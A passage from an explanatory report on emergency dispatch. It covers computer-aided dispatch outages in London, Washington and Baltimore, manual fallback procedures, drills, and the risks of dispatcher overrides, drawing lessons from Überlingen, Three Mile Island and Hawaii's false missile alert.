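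Staff could still correct some errors, but the new arrangements made it hard. An allocator could look for a better vehicle, but clicking on one reserved it, so nobody else could use it while she tried to reach the crew. Managers had also asked everyone to minimize radio conversations. This helped data messages get through, but crews and allocators no longer discovered wrong or duplicate assignments by talking to each other. Meanwhile, people still waiting for an ambulance called again to ask where it was, and the average wait for an answer peaked at about 10 minutes.

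The inquiry found that the two days were not exceptionally busy, although the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, had told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992). On both days, the service carried fewer patients than its daily average for October, and the number of calls, adjusted for repeats, was only 6% above average. The inquiry also concluded that the computer had not failed in a technical sense on those days. It had mostly worked as its designers intended, but the data were not good enough for the design.

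### The backup that did not start

On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to working partly by hand. Call-takers typed in and printed the details, staff contacted the nearest ambulance station to find a vehicle, and the computer sent instructions to the crew. With extra call-takers on each shift, this worked reasonably well for a week.

Shortly after 2 am on 4 November, the system slowed down and then locked up. Restarting the workstations did not help. Staff listened to the recordings of calls to make sure they had accounted for every one, then switched entirely to paper, telephone and radio. Disruption was minor because few people were calling at that hour.

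About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time the system sent out a vehicle. When the memory ran out, a second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set this up only for the paperless version of the system, so the service had no backup once it fell back to using printers. The printers were a late, temporary addition, and nobody had tested what would happen if the server failed while they were in use.

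The 2017 failure had a similar cause. A software upgrade 18 months earlier had stopped the database from emptying its recycle bin properly, and on the busiest night of the year the process managing the bin used up all the system's resources. Both systems slowed down before they stopped, so a centre could include the software's response time among the thresholds it sets in advance for switching to its fallback.

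### How many people died in 1992?

Later accounts often give a death toll. *Safety failure*, a page on the University of Cambridge's computer science site, gives a figure of about 20, and Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009) mentions reports of up to 30. The figure of 20 was already circulating when South West Thames Regional Health Authority published the inquiry's report. The inquiry responded that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for a death in any of them.

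The period covered by those 26 cases begins almost a year before the failure, so they are not a count of its victims. The Independent reported just before publication that the inquiry was expected to mention more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, which may be a garbled version of the same number. The coroners' conclusions do not prove that the delays killed nobody, because the inquiry reported within four months and it is often impossible to say whether a patient would have survived if the ambulance had come sooner. Nobody has established how many deaths, if any, resulted from the long delays that the inquiry found.

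### Washington, Baltimore and Vermont

On 2 August 2024, a contractor in Washington, DC, meant to update a few test devices but sent the change to every device, which took down the city's dispatch software. At about the same time, a five-month-old baby stopped breathing. Fox 5 DC's *DC addresses problems with 911 call center response following outage* gives the official timeline.

| Time | What happened |
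|---|---|
| 12:39:27 | The first call enters the queue and disconnects after 54 seconds |
| 12:40 | The dispatch software goes down |
| 12:51:00 | A call-taker answers the father, who is giving CPR |
| 12:53:43 | Dispatchers send three units, including Medic 31, which is already on another call |
| 12:58:02 | Ambulance 28 arrives |
| 13:05:20 | Ambulance 28's crew learns that Medic 31 is still on the other call |
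| 13:14:16 | The baby leaves for hospital |

The city's 911 director blamed the 54-second wait on a shortage of staff. The outage did not cause it, because the telephones run on a separate system. Once a call-taker had answered the father, dispatchers sent help in under three minutes, even though call-takers had to write on four-part forms that runners then carried to the police, fire and ambulance desks. The clearest problem with working by hand was that dispatchers no longer knew which crews were free. They dispatched Medic 31, and the crew with the baby did not learn that Medic 31 was busy elsewhere until nearly 12 minutes later. NBC Washington reported that an ambulance crew half a mile away appeared to have responded on its own after hearing the call for help over the radio.

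The baby died. The fire department's acting medical director said the child had no pulse from the moment the first responder arrived, according to WTOP's *Aging technology, IT failures largely to blame for DC 911 breakdowns* (2024). The city administrator, Kevin Donahue, told The Washington Informer that the first few minutes of manual dispatching are the hardest, because staff have to radio each unit to find out whether it is available. Washington's staff had some recent practice at this. NBC Washington reported that Donahue had counted 18 disruptions to the system since the previous December, six of which affected dispatching. The system usually had one or two outages a year.

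In Baltimore, the software also links the police and fire departments. When it failed on 24 June 2025, police officers were trying to get medics for Dontae Melton, who had approached a police vehicle for help and later died in custody. The Daily Record (2026) reported that officers asked for medics five times. They waited about 40 minutes. Belson, in *CAD outage, confusion highlighted in Baltimore in-custody death*, described some confusion as dispatchers, officers and firefighters discussed the outage over the radio. A paper system therefore needs a reliable way to pass requests between departments and have the recipient confirm each one.

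Vermont's police and other responders have been without their dispatch and records software since 17 November 2026, when the state took it offline because of a security threat. Brattleboro's police chief said the outage did not slow the response (Solsaa, 2026, *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*). But officers now arrive knowing less about the situation and the people involved, which can make a call more dangerous. The state hopes to have a temporary system by the end of the year and to train staff on it in January, so some departments could be without the software for a couple of months.

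A working backup system can save staff from having to dispatch on paper. San Francisco's dispatch software failed for about two and a half hours shortly after the city reopened its renovated 911 centre. A city spokesperson told KTVU that staff immediately switched to a second system and that dispatching was not affected (*Newly revamped San Francisco 911 dispatch center suffers computer outage*).

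### Switching to paper

The centre in the earlier example receives 60 calls an hour. Suppose its software locks up at 18:20, with 30 calls waiting and 40 ambulances on duty.

Somebody first has to declare that the system has failed. *Dispatch Center CAD System Failure Procedures* (Santa Barbara County Sheriff's Office, 2019) defines a failure as being unable to process and dispatch calls, or the apparent loss of vehicle computers across all agencies. If no supervisor is on duty, the most senior dispatcher acts as supervisor. Everyone should then stop using the software at the same moment, so that call records aren't split between the screen and paper.

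Next, staff freeze the queue and print it. If the screens no longer respond, they have to reconstruct the queue from call recordings, as London did in November 1992. A centre that prints its queue automatically every ten minutes would need to reconstruct only about ten calls. Someone should also count the sheets to check that none are missing. Earlier in 1992, London failed to send an ambulance to one incident because its details were still in the memory of a printer that was switched off.

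A dispatcher then radios every ambulance to ask where it is and whether it is free. Calling 40 ambulances takes four minutes at six seconds each. If a cardiac arrest call comes in during that time, the dispatcher should interrupt the roll call and ask for the nearest free crew. She should treat a crew's status as unknown until it answers, and a patient as not covered until a crew accepts the call. These checks might have revealed Medic 31's other call sooner.

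Meanwhile, the supervisor assigns roles. Call-takers fill in forms, runners carry them, and an allocator sits beside a radio operator for each part of the city. One person keeps the board showing where the vehicles are, and another numbers the forms and looks for duplicates. The supervisor should do none of these jobs herself, because someone has to watch the whole room. This may be difficult at a short-staffed centre. *OUC's Risk Mitigation Infrastructure* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) found that 30% of shifts in Washington fell below the minimum of 40 people between December 2024 and April 2025, and that supervisors often took calls and dispatched units themselves. Working on paper takes more people than using software, and the minimum of 40 includes only call-takers and dispatchers, not runners.

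Staff can keep the normal priorities if they have the protocol on cards and can use them quickly enough. If they can't, three piles may do:

- patients who are unconscious or not breathing normally
- other patients for whom minutes matter, such as those with chest pain or heavy bleeding
- everyone else, in the order they called

Putting all low-priority patients in the last pile is crude, but the Swedish trial suggests that it may lose little accuracy, since unaided staff there were only slightly better than chance at telling which low-priority patient was sicker. Having a nurse ring these patients back is more useful than sorting them further. On New Year's Day 2017, extra clinicians in London's control rooms helped spot patients who were getting worse and changed their priority where necessary.

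Crews also need to know that the control room can no longer see them on a map. They have to report by voice when they set off, arrive and become free. London Ambulance Service decided after its outage that crews as well as control-room staff needed regular refresher training for this reason. Some crews may start choosing their own calls. The Southeast Missourian reported that the Los Angeles County sheriff's department officially adopted this practice when its software failed at the start of 2025, and kept track of calls by hand at its stations. A crew that chooses its own call can save time, as in Washington, but it must tell the dispatcher, who may otherwise send a second crew to the same patient or count on the first crew for another patient.

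If calls still arrive faster than staff can handle them, the centre needs outside help. Oakland's police temporarily moved their 911 operations to the county sheriff in October 2026 after losing their telephones, internet and dispatch software, according to *Calif. Police Department Restricts Responses After 911, Dispatch Systems Go Down* (2026). In a regional disaster, neighbouring centres may be just as busy, as London's were, so it makes sense to have at least one partner far enough away to be unaffected.

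### Switching back

Suppose engineers get the software running again at 20:00. By then the centre has used 130 paper forms, 30 for calls that were already waiting and 100 for new ones. Staff should keep using paper forms while they test the system with a few invented calls. Once they trust it, they agree on a time, say 20:10, after which they enter every new call into the software.

When dispatchers return to the software, they first enter the patients who are still waiting, starting with the most urgent. Each entry needs the original time of the call. If the software uses the time of entry instead, a woman who rang at 18:30 will be placed behind a man with the same code who rang at 20:11. The software also still shows the ambulances where they were at 18:20, so the dispatcher needs to do a second roll call before accepting any of its proposals.

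A simple count shows whether a call has gone missing. Every form should belong to exactly one group:

- still waiting: 55
- with a crew or finished: 52
- repeat calls about the same incident: 15
- cancelled: 8

The forms add up to 130. If the total were 129, staff could check the form numbers to find the missing one. They should add a repeat call to the original incident, because the software might send another ambulance if the call is entered separately. If each entry takes two minutes, four people can enter the 55 waiting calls in just under half an hour. They can enter the finished calls the next day.

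London had trouble with this step in 2017 because staff gave each paper form a CAD number only afterwards, which made it easy to match a form to the wrong call. The review recommended putting the form's own number in the call log and giving it to the crew for the patient's record, so that all three would match from the start. It also asked staff to record the time when a call was cancelled, because otherwise nobody could tell how long the patient had waited. Reviewers of London's earlier outages had found "ghost calls", presumably entries for incidents that had already ended or duplicates of other entries.

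### Why people forget how to do it

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can of a job and leave the rest to people, who must also take over when the automation fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and they are slow to recall knowledge they rarely need. The more reliable the automation, the less practice operators get. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

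She also pointed out that an operator needs a current picture of the situation as well as general skill. Plant operators who worked by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A dispatcher whose screen freezes has no such time. After an evening of accepting the software's proposals, the dispatcher may have little idea where the ambulances are, even if they once knew how to run a control room on paper.

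The old London system relied on these skills. Staff found addresses in map books, kept track of vehicles from radio messages and recognised duplicate calls from memory. The inquiry considered this work slow and prone to error even when people did it every day. Software skills can fade too. London trained its staff on the new software well before its planned launch in January 1992, and they had forgotten much of the training by the time they needed it in October.

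A centre can easily neglect this kind of practice, as Washington's did. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General found that most of the staff it interviewed did not know about the centre's plan for continuing to operate in an emergency. The centre had prepared some training materials, for example on working the telephones by hand in a power cut, but did not systematically give them to staff. One employee said that the centre took part in quarterly exercises with the city's emergency management agency but had held no internal ones. The centre has since replied that all its personnel have taken part in exercises, most recently in March 2026.

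### What a drill should practise

Before its 2017 failure, London held five planned outages in 2014 and 2015 to test its arrangements. It also had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, eight of them with no reported effect. Yet NHS England's review found that the plans were not robust enough for a failure at the busiest time of the year. The good result in April 2017 does not show how the plans would work at a busy time either, because the service had chosen a quiet night to begin.

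Practice may also be too infrequent. London had been holding five maintenance sessions a year but considered that generally unsustainable. After the failure, it planned an average of at least two and a half a year, so that each of its five shifts would get one every two years. Someone who joins a shift just after its session could therefore wait two years for their first night of working on paper.

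A drill should therefore cover what staff are least likely to get right without practice. It should start without warning and include the first radio roll call, a staff shortage and a second emergency at the same time. It should continue until staff have put every call back into the software. In some drills, the system should slow down gradually instead of stopping, so the supervisor has to decide when to abandon it. The centre can measure how long each call takes from answer to dispatch, how many forms are incomplete, how often staff think a busy ambulance is free, and how many calls they lose or duplicate when they return to the software.

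On a Saturday night, a second team could work through the evening's calls on paper in another room while the software keeps handling them, since it would be wrong to switch off working software for a test. The centre could then compare the two sets of decisions to find out at what number of calls an hour the paper team starts to fall behind. This would not test the crews or the radio channel, so the centre would still need some quiet nights on which everyone works on paper for real.

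## How does manual correction create new errors?

An override can do harm even when the software is working and the dispatcher has a good reason for it. Dispatch services have documented some of these harms, including delays to other callers, crews working from conflicting information, and the extra work of sorting calls by hand. Evidence on retracting a mistaken order comes mainly from public warning systems. Arguments that overrides cause harm by lasting too long, being reversed by software, or treating callers unequally rely on evidence from other fields and simple reasoning about queues.

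### The people who wait longer

Suppose eight patients are waiting, one ambulance is free now, and another becomes free every 15 minutes. The eighth patient will wait 105 minutes. If a dispatcher moves her to the front, she waits 105 minutes less, and the other seven each wait 15 minutes longer, for a combined 105 minutes. The total wait is unchanged, so the override helps only if delay is more dangerous for her than for the people she overtakes.

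The harm done by moving one patient ahead of others depends on who those others are. Suppose that each minute of delay does 10 units of harm to each of the first two patients, 2 units to each of the next five, and 5 units to the eighth. Moving the eighth patient to the front does a little good, because her 5 units exceed the average for the first seven, which is 30 ÷ 7, or about 4.3. Moving her to third place does three times as much good, because she then overtakes only patients whom delay harms less than it harms her.

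| Change | Harm the eighth patient avoids | Harm to the other seven | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| To first place, one ambulance | 105 × 5 = 525 | 15 × 30 = 450 | 75 |
| To third place, one ambulance | 75 × 5 = 375 | 15 × 10 = 150 | 225 |
| To first place, two ambulances | 105 × 5 = 525 | 30 × 30 = 900 | −375 |
| To third place, two ambulances | 75 × 5 = 375 | 30 × 10 = 300 | 75 |

The last two rows show the harm from sending a second ambulance that the patient turns out not to need. Everyone she overtakes then waits 30 minutes longer instead of 15. The extra ambulance also delays anyone behind eighth place by 15 minutes, whereas changing only the order would not affect them. If three more patients were waiting there, each losing 2 units a minute, they would lose 90 units in total, more than the gain in the last row.

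The delays from overrides also add up. Each override may look reasonable by itself because it delays the man at the front of this queue by only 15 minutes, but after six he has waited an extra hour and a half. If dispatchers move a new call to the front every 15 minutes, no ambulance ever reaches him. His risk may also rise as he waits, since a patient who is safe for the first hour can be in danger by the fourth.

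When a service has too few ambulances, a dispatcher who moves one call up the queue makes other patients wait longer. How much harm the extra waiting does will differ from queue to queue. CAD could help by listing, before the dispatcher confirms an override, who would wait longer and how long each of them has already waited. It should also make moving a call to third place as easy as moving it to first. A centre could limit how many times staff may overtake a call before a nurse has to ring the patient.

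### When one crew follows the machine and another follows a person

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground controllers. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units issue coordinated advisories for one crew to climb and the other to descend. That night, the controller in Zurich noticed the conflict seven seconds before these advisories appeared and gave his own instruction.

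| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend, which the pilot follows |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advisory to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
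| 21:35:24 | TCAS advisory to climb faster; descent continues | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) had issued an advisory to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. He did not know that either crew had received an advisory. The Boeing crew reported theirs 23 seconds after it appeared, but another crew was calling him at the same moment and he did not notice the message.

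The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. Either source of instructions alone could have kept them apart. BFU found that the controller's instruction, although late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on an aviation website, quotes the report as finding that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

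The rules of the time did not settle whether the controller or the advisory had priority. According to a later letter from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, it had circulated training guidance in 1997 that pilots should follow the advisory if the two conflicted. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to MiGFlug.

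The current rule, as given in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, applies to both pilots and controllers. Pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must tell the controller about the advisory as soon as their workload permits. From then on, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller resumes responsibility for separating the aircraft only after acknowledging that the crew has returned, or is returning, to its clearance.

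Pilots often fail to follow this rule properly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar recordings from central European airspace and concluded that crews often do not fly advisories correctly. A summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, covers 1,176 advisories. By one method of assessment, 38% of crews were climbing or descending as required eight seconds after an advisory appeared; by another, 55% were.

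The results of the two methods differed far more for the most dangerous error. The first method showed 34% of crews moving in the opposite direction to the advisory, and the second showed only 1%. The second method makes more allowance for the time an aircraft needs to switch between climbing and descending. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, gave only the 34% figure. The finding that compliance is low is therefore more secure than the claim that a third of crews go the wrong way.

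A dispatch centre has no reason to copy the part of the rule that gives the machine priority. TCAS gets priority because it has already coordinated with the other aircraft, which a controller working from a radar screen cannot know. In dispatch, the dispatcher usually has information that the system lacks. If she diverts an ambulance by radio, she knows where it is going, but CAD has no record of the change until someone enters it. Meanwhile, a colleague may accept CAD's proposal to send the same ambulance to someone else.

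Something similar happened during Washington's 2024 outage, when dispatchers assigned a medic unit that was still busy elsewhere. The software was down at the time, so the incident is only indirect evidence about overrides made while it is running.

The centre does need the rest of the aviation rule, which specifies whose instruction counts and when that changes back. For example, a voice instruction from the dispatcher could outrank the screen in the vehicle until she has entered the diversion in CAD and the crew has confirmed it. Crews also need a standard reply to a conflicting order. IFATCA recommends that pilots answer "Unable, TCAS RA", so the controller knows that they will not comply and why.

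### Trusting the wrong gauge

During the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor system. The valve was on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

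The operators did so because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. This normally means that there is more water in the system, and they had learned to keep the level within limits. If the system "went solid", or filled completely with water, no steam would be left to cushion changes in pressure. But the open valve had lowered the pressure so far that water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators trusted the level even though the sharp drop in pressure did not fit their explanation.

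The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with a relief valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the flow of emergency cooling water. It also found that the plant's managers and engineers had difficulty analysing events. A second opinion may therefore be of little use if everyone relies on the same misleading gauge.

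Afterwards, American plants had to include specific criteria for stopping the injection in their emergency procedures. Under *ES-1.1 SI Termination*, one plant's procedure for stopping it, crews may begin only once the plant meets those criteria. Water level alone is no longer enough, so crews also check *subcooling*, how far the water is below its boiling point at the current pressure. Salem Unit 1's *SGTR with LOCA*, a procedure for a different kind of leak, has crews watch both subcooling and level throughout.

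*EOP-TRIP-3 — SI Termination*, a set of unofficial study notes for operators, gives an example that meets the criteria. The pressure is steady, the water is 10°F below boiling, and the pressurizer is 30% full with the level rising. At Three Mile Island the level was also rising, but the pressure was falling and water was boiling in the system.

NRC's *Issue 8* describes a gap in the new criteria. In August 1980 and January 1981, crews at two plants stopped the injection in less than two minutes, which seemed too fast for a thorough check. At one plant, H. B. Robinson, the criteria were in the procedure for a loss of coolant. An operator would open that procedure only after deciding that the injection was needed, and no criteria existed for that decision. An operator who mistook a needed injection for a false alarm would therefore never see the criteria meant to keep him from stopping it.

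False alarms were common enough to make that mistake likely. Some plants had many unneeded injections, and operators usually stopped them within one to eight minutes. The NRC worried that this practice was training operators to stop necessary injections too. It suggested, among other things, clear criteria for telling the two apart and equipment changes to reduce false starts. A dispatcher who sees mostly false cardiac-arrest alerts could similarly get used to overriding them, including the real ones.

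In a flood, the length of the queue can mislead a dispatch manager much as the water level misled the operators. Suppose the number of calls waiting from one district falls from 30 to 5. She concludes the district is recovering and sends two of its ambulances elsewhere, but the phone mast has lost power and people there can no longer get through. She needs a second measurement to distinguish recovery from a phone failure, such as the number of mobile phones connected in the district or a radio report from a crew there. The centre should include that check in the conditions for moving ambulances out of a district, not in a separate procedure for telephone failures, which she would have no reason to open.

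This example is invented, but the clearing of London's exception queue in 1992 was a real dispatch correction based on a mistaken understanding of the situation.

### Orders that nobody has planned to take back

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The agency was holding a drill, but the recording that started it wrongly included the words "this is not a drill".

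The agency recognised the mistake almost immediately but took 38 minutes to correct it on the systems that had carried the warning. According to the timeline Wiley (2018) gave the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, the agency's director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, and staff cancelled it at 8:12. The cancellation stopped equipment from repeating the warning, but it did not remove the warning from phones that had already received it or send anyone an all-clear.

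The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20, but staff did not meet to discuss sending one to phones and broadcasters until 8:27. They wanted advice from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) on which type of message to use. After an earlier attempt failed, they got the advice in a call that began at 8:30. An official then had to write the message, which went out at 8:45.

*FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)*, a 2018 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that Hawaii already had the authority to correct its false missile alert. Staff at the state's emergency management agency told the inspectors that they knew this but thought it prudent to ask permission, given how serious the first message had been. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testified for the FCC that the checklist used in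 the drill had no procedure for correcting a false alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

According to McGinnis, the FCC expected to recommend that more than one qualified person check any alert that will reach a large share of the population. A second check would have stopped the false alert in Hawaii, because the other officers who heard the recording knew that it was a drill. The FCC also expected to recommend that agencies write procedures for false alerts and send each correction over the same systems as the original message. According to HI-EMA's *Hawaii Emergency Management Agency statement on missile launch false alarm*, the agency introduced a two-person rule and a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds.

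Some agencies may not have had software capable of even the first step. FEMA's system was open to 1,030 state and local authorities, but DHS OIG found that FEMA did not require their software to be able to preview or cancel an alert. FEMA agreed to require such critical functions.

Seven years later, Los Angeles County corrected a false warning in about half the time. On 9 January 2025, a warning about the Kenneth Fire that was meant for a few neighbourhoods went to nearly 10 million people, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025). The map of the evacuation area had not reached the federal alert system, and the software company had not told the county it was missing. Long Beach Post reported that the county sent a correction within 20 minutes, but another erroneous message went out the next day.

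These cases come from emergency management, though neither was an override of a priority list. They apply most directly to rule changes, which can also reach many people before anyone notices a mistake. For example, a manager might order call-takers to send people with minor injuries to a clinic instead of putting them in the ambulance queue. If the clinic then floods, lifting the order stops call-takers from sending more people there, but someone still has to find the numbers of the 40 callers already on their way and phone them.

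Before giving such an order, the manager should therefore have staff draft the message that would reverse it and keep a list of everyone the order affects. It also makes sense to require less approval to reverse the order than to give it, since every minute of delay leaves more people acting on the mistake.

### Overrides that outlast their reason

An override that stays on too long is hard to notice because the calls it raises look like any other urgent calls on the screen, and the person who gave the order may have gone home. Suppose that during a power cut a centre raises the priority of everyone who depends on home oxygen. The power returns at 22:00, but nobody cancels the override until 07:00. If five such calls come in each hour, 45 people get priority they no longer need. If each call overtakes four others and delays them by 15 minutes, the override causes 180 unnecessary delays, or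 45 hours of waiting in total.

At Überlingen, the controller did not know that technicians' work on the radar system that night had disabled the visual warning his screens usually showed when two aircraft were getting too close. He had received only general information about the work, and nothing on the screens indicated that the warning was unavailable. BFU calculated that the warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, almost two minutes before he acted. BFU recommended that controllers' workstations indicate when the warning is not working.

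Crews can switch TCAS to a mode that warns of traffic but gives no advisories, which IFATCA suggests considering in cases such as an engine failure. The TCAS study recorded an average of 50 aircraft a day in this mode in central European airspace. It did not examine why. Some crews probably had good reasons, and others may have forgotten to switch back. Another 122 flights a day had TCAS out of service, and 14 aircraft flew without it for two weeks.

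Dispatch centres could well have the same problem, but this is an inference from aviation. Besides an expiry time, the best protection is probably a line at the top of every dispatcher's screen that lists each rule change in force, who ordered it and when it ends. The outgoing supervisor should go through that list aloud with the incoming one. In Hawaii, the two supervisors misunderstood each other at the shift change, so nobody was supervising the day shift when the drill began.

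### When the software undoes the change

An override can also end too soon if the software recalculates the ranking. Suppose a dispatcher drags a call to the top of the queue at 19:42. At 19:45 a call-taker corrects the spelling of the address, CAD re-sorts all the calls by code, and the call drops back to eleventh place. The dispatcher has already turned to something else and assumes an ambulance is on its way.

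People often stop watching once a correction seems to have worked. The controller at Überlingen saw on his screen that the Tupolev had begun to descend and went back to an Airbus crew that was calling him. He was firmly convinced that he had averted the danger, and the BFU thought he would otherwise have kept watching.

According to the study notes on EOP-TRIP-3, operators at a nuclear plant must reset the signal that started the emergency equipment before they can regain manual control of it. After the reset, some of the equipment may not start automatically when it is next needed. ES-1.1 warns crews that if the plant then loses outside power, only certain pumps will start automatically and staff will have to act manually. The NRC also wanted procedures for recovering from an unneeded injection to ensure that operators' actions would not block a later automatic start.

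If dispatch software can freely change the priority of a call after a dispatcher overrides it, the override may be lost. If the override locks the call's priority, the software may fail to raise it when the patient stops breathing. A minimum priority would avoid both problems, because the software could still raise the call's priority but could not lower it without a dispatcher's agreement. Centres can test what their software does by overriding an invented call, changing its address and then changing an answer about breathing.

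### More work when there is least time

Overrides take time, and staff have the most reason to make them when they are busiest. Suppose a dispatcher handles 12 calls an hour and spends four minutes on each, which leaves her 12 minutes. If each override takes two extra minutes, including checking with the call-taker, telling the crew and entering the reason, six overrides use up her spare time. Any further override delays every later caller as well as the callers it moves down the queue.

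Dispatch staff in the Swedish trial took about twice as long to choose between waiting patients when they had no risk score, although the way the trial timed them may explain part of the gap. Callers moved down the queue also create more work. A man who was told to expect an ambulance in half an hour will probably ring again after 45 minutes, and staff have to answer. Hawaii's agency had this problem on a much larger scale when so many people called about the missile warning that some could not get through.

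The Überlingen report describes how extra tasks can take over a person's attention. One of the two controllers on duty had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. The other was working at two stations with separate radio frequencies. In the five minutes before the collision, he paid more attention to an Airbus landing late at Friedrichshafen and tried to phone that airport while his main telephone system was off and the backup was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict more than two minutes before the collision and tried to ring Zurich, but could not get through.

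A manager in the room was responsible for supporting the controller during the technical work, but the controller did not know this. The two assistants who were there for part of the time did not ask whether he needed more help, and he did not think to ask for it. BFU recommended that at least two controllers be on active duty at all times, with others to cover their breaks.

In a dispatch room, the supervisor should watch for signs of overload and have the authority to take work away from an overloaded colleague. Staff at their limit should reserve single-case overrides for patients who are clearly in much more danger than those they would move ahead of, since small improvements in the order may take more time than they save.

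### Callers who insist

If dispatchers upgrade callers for insisting, overrides will favour people who complain over others who are just as sick. Suppose that 100 people in each of two districts are waiting, all equally sick. In the first district 30 ring back to complain, and in the second 10 do, perhaps because fewer of them speak the dispatcher's language or expect complaining to help. Dispatchers upgrade half of those who ring back in each district, so the first district gets 15 upgrades and the second gets 5, although staff treated everyone who rang back in the same way. The people who did not ring back wait longer, and 90 of them live in the second district, compared with 70 in the first.

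Dispatchers may also judge callers differently based on who they are. The closest evidence is that weaker American bail judges said they gave more weight to factors such as race than stronger judges did. Courtrooms differ from dispatch rooms in many ways, so this is a reason to check for the problem, but not a basis for estimating its size.

Banning overrides would not guarantee equal treatment, because the algorithm's inputs can be unequal. A caller who struggles to describe a symptom in English may get too low a code, and a dispatcher who notices the difficulty can correct it. Seattle's 2019 memo warned of a similar risk that software that analyses calls could be biased by accent.

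A better safeguard is for a nurse to ring every waiting patient at set intervals and ask the same questions, with an interpreter where necessary, so that the centre gets new information about quiet callers as well as insistent ones. The centre can also compare how often staff upgrade patients with the same code from different districts or language groups. A difference doesn't prove unfairness, since one group may have been sicker, so reviewers should also look at what crews found. If the upgraded patients from one district were consistently less sick than those from another, staff may have been upgrading them on weaker evidence. But the averages can differ even when staff apply the same standard to both groups, so reviewers would still need to listen to some of the calls.

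## Who answers for an override, or for failing to make one?

A dispatcher who follows the protocol can cite it in her defence if the patient dies, but one who overrides it has to explain why she trusted her own judgement over it. This difference can affect a dispatcher's decision during the call, before anyone reviews it.

### Why following the protocol feels safer

*Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 dispatchers in Oslo, all nurses or paramedics. Their protocol, the Norwegian Index, lists symptoms and the response for each, and is meant to support medical judgement, not replace it. Many of the dispatchers nevertheless followed it strictly and sent ambulances they thought were unnecessary. One said that staff are always told they are within acceptable limits if they follow the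 protocol, so it becomes "your lifeline". Trainers had warned new staff to expect a complaint at some point, and one supervisor had said that nobody gets credit for not sending an ambulance.

An earlier study at the same centre found that dispatchers recognised 77% of strokes, but only 16% of the patients they treated as suspected strokes had had one. Fear of complaints explains at most some of these false alarms, because strokes are hard to recognise by telephone and dispatch protocols lean towards overtriage anyway.

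The dispatchers also had little to support their own judgement if someone challenged it. They seldom had time to consult a colleague or the on-call doctor, and they rarely learned what had been wrong with a patient. The centre used to review some of each dispatcher's calls every year, but had stopped because it was busy and had new staff to train.

The dispatchers were volunteers from one centre, and the interviewer had once worked for Norway's health supervision authority, which may have affected how they spoke about complaints. Jamtli and colleagues did not count complaints either, so the study shows what dispatchers believe protects them, which may not be what actually protects them.

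Fear of complaints probably discourages nurses from lowering a priority more than from raising one. Suppose a nurse is sure that 20 callers do not need the ambulances the protocol would send, and she is right about 19. If she sends none, the people who get the 19 ambulances she rightly freed will never know she helped them, but the twentieth patient's family will know whom to complain about. When she raises a priority, she helps the patient on the phone, and the patient who waits longer as a result rarely learns why. A centre that reviews only complaints will therefore hear about bad downgrades and miss most bad upgrades.

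### Blaming the person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they could barely have prevented. She compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where operators had learned to trust a gauge that misled them.

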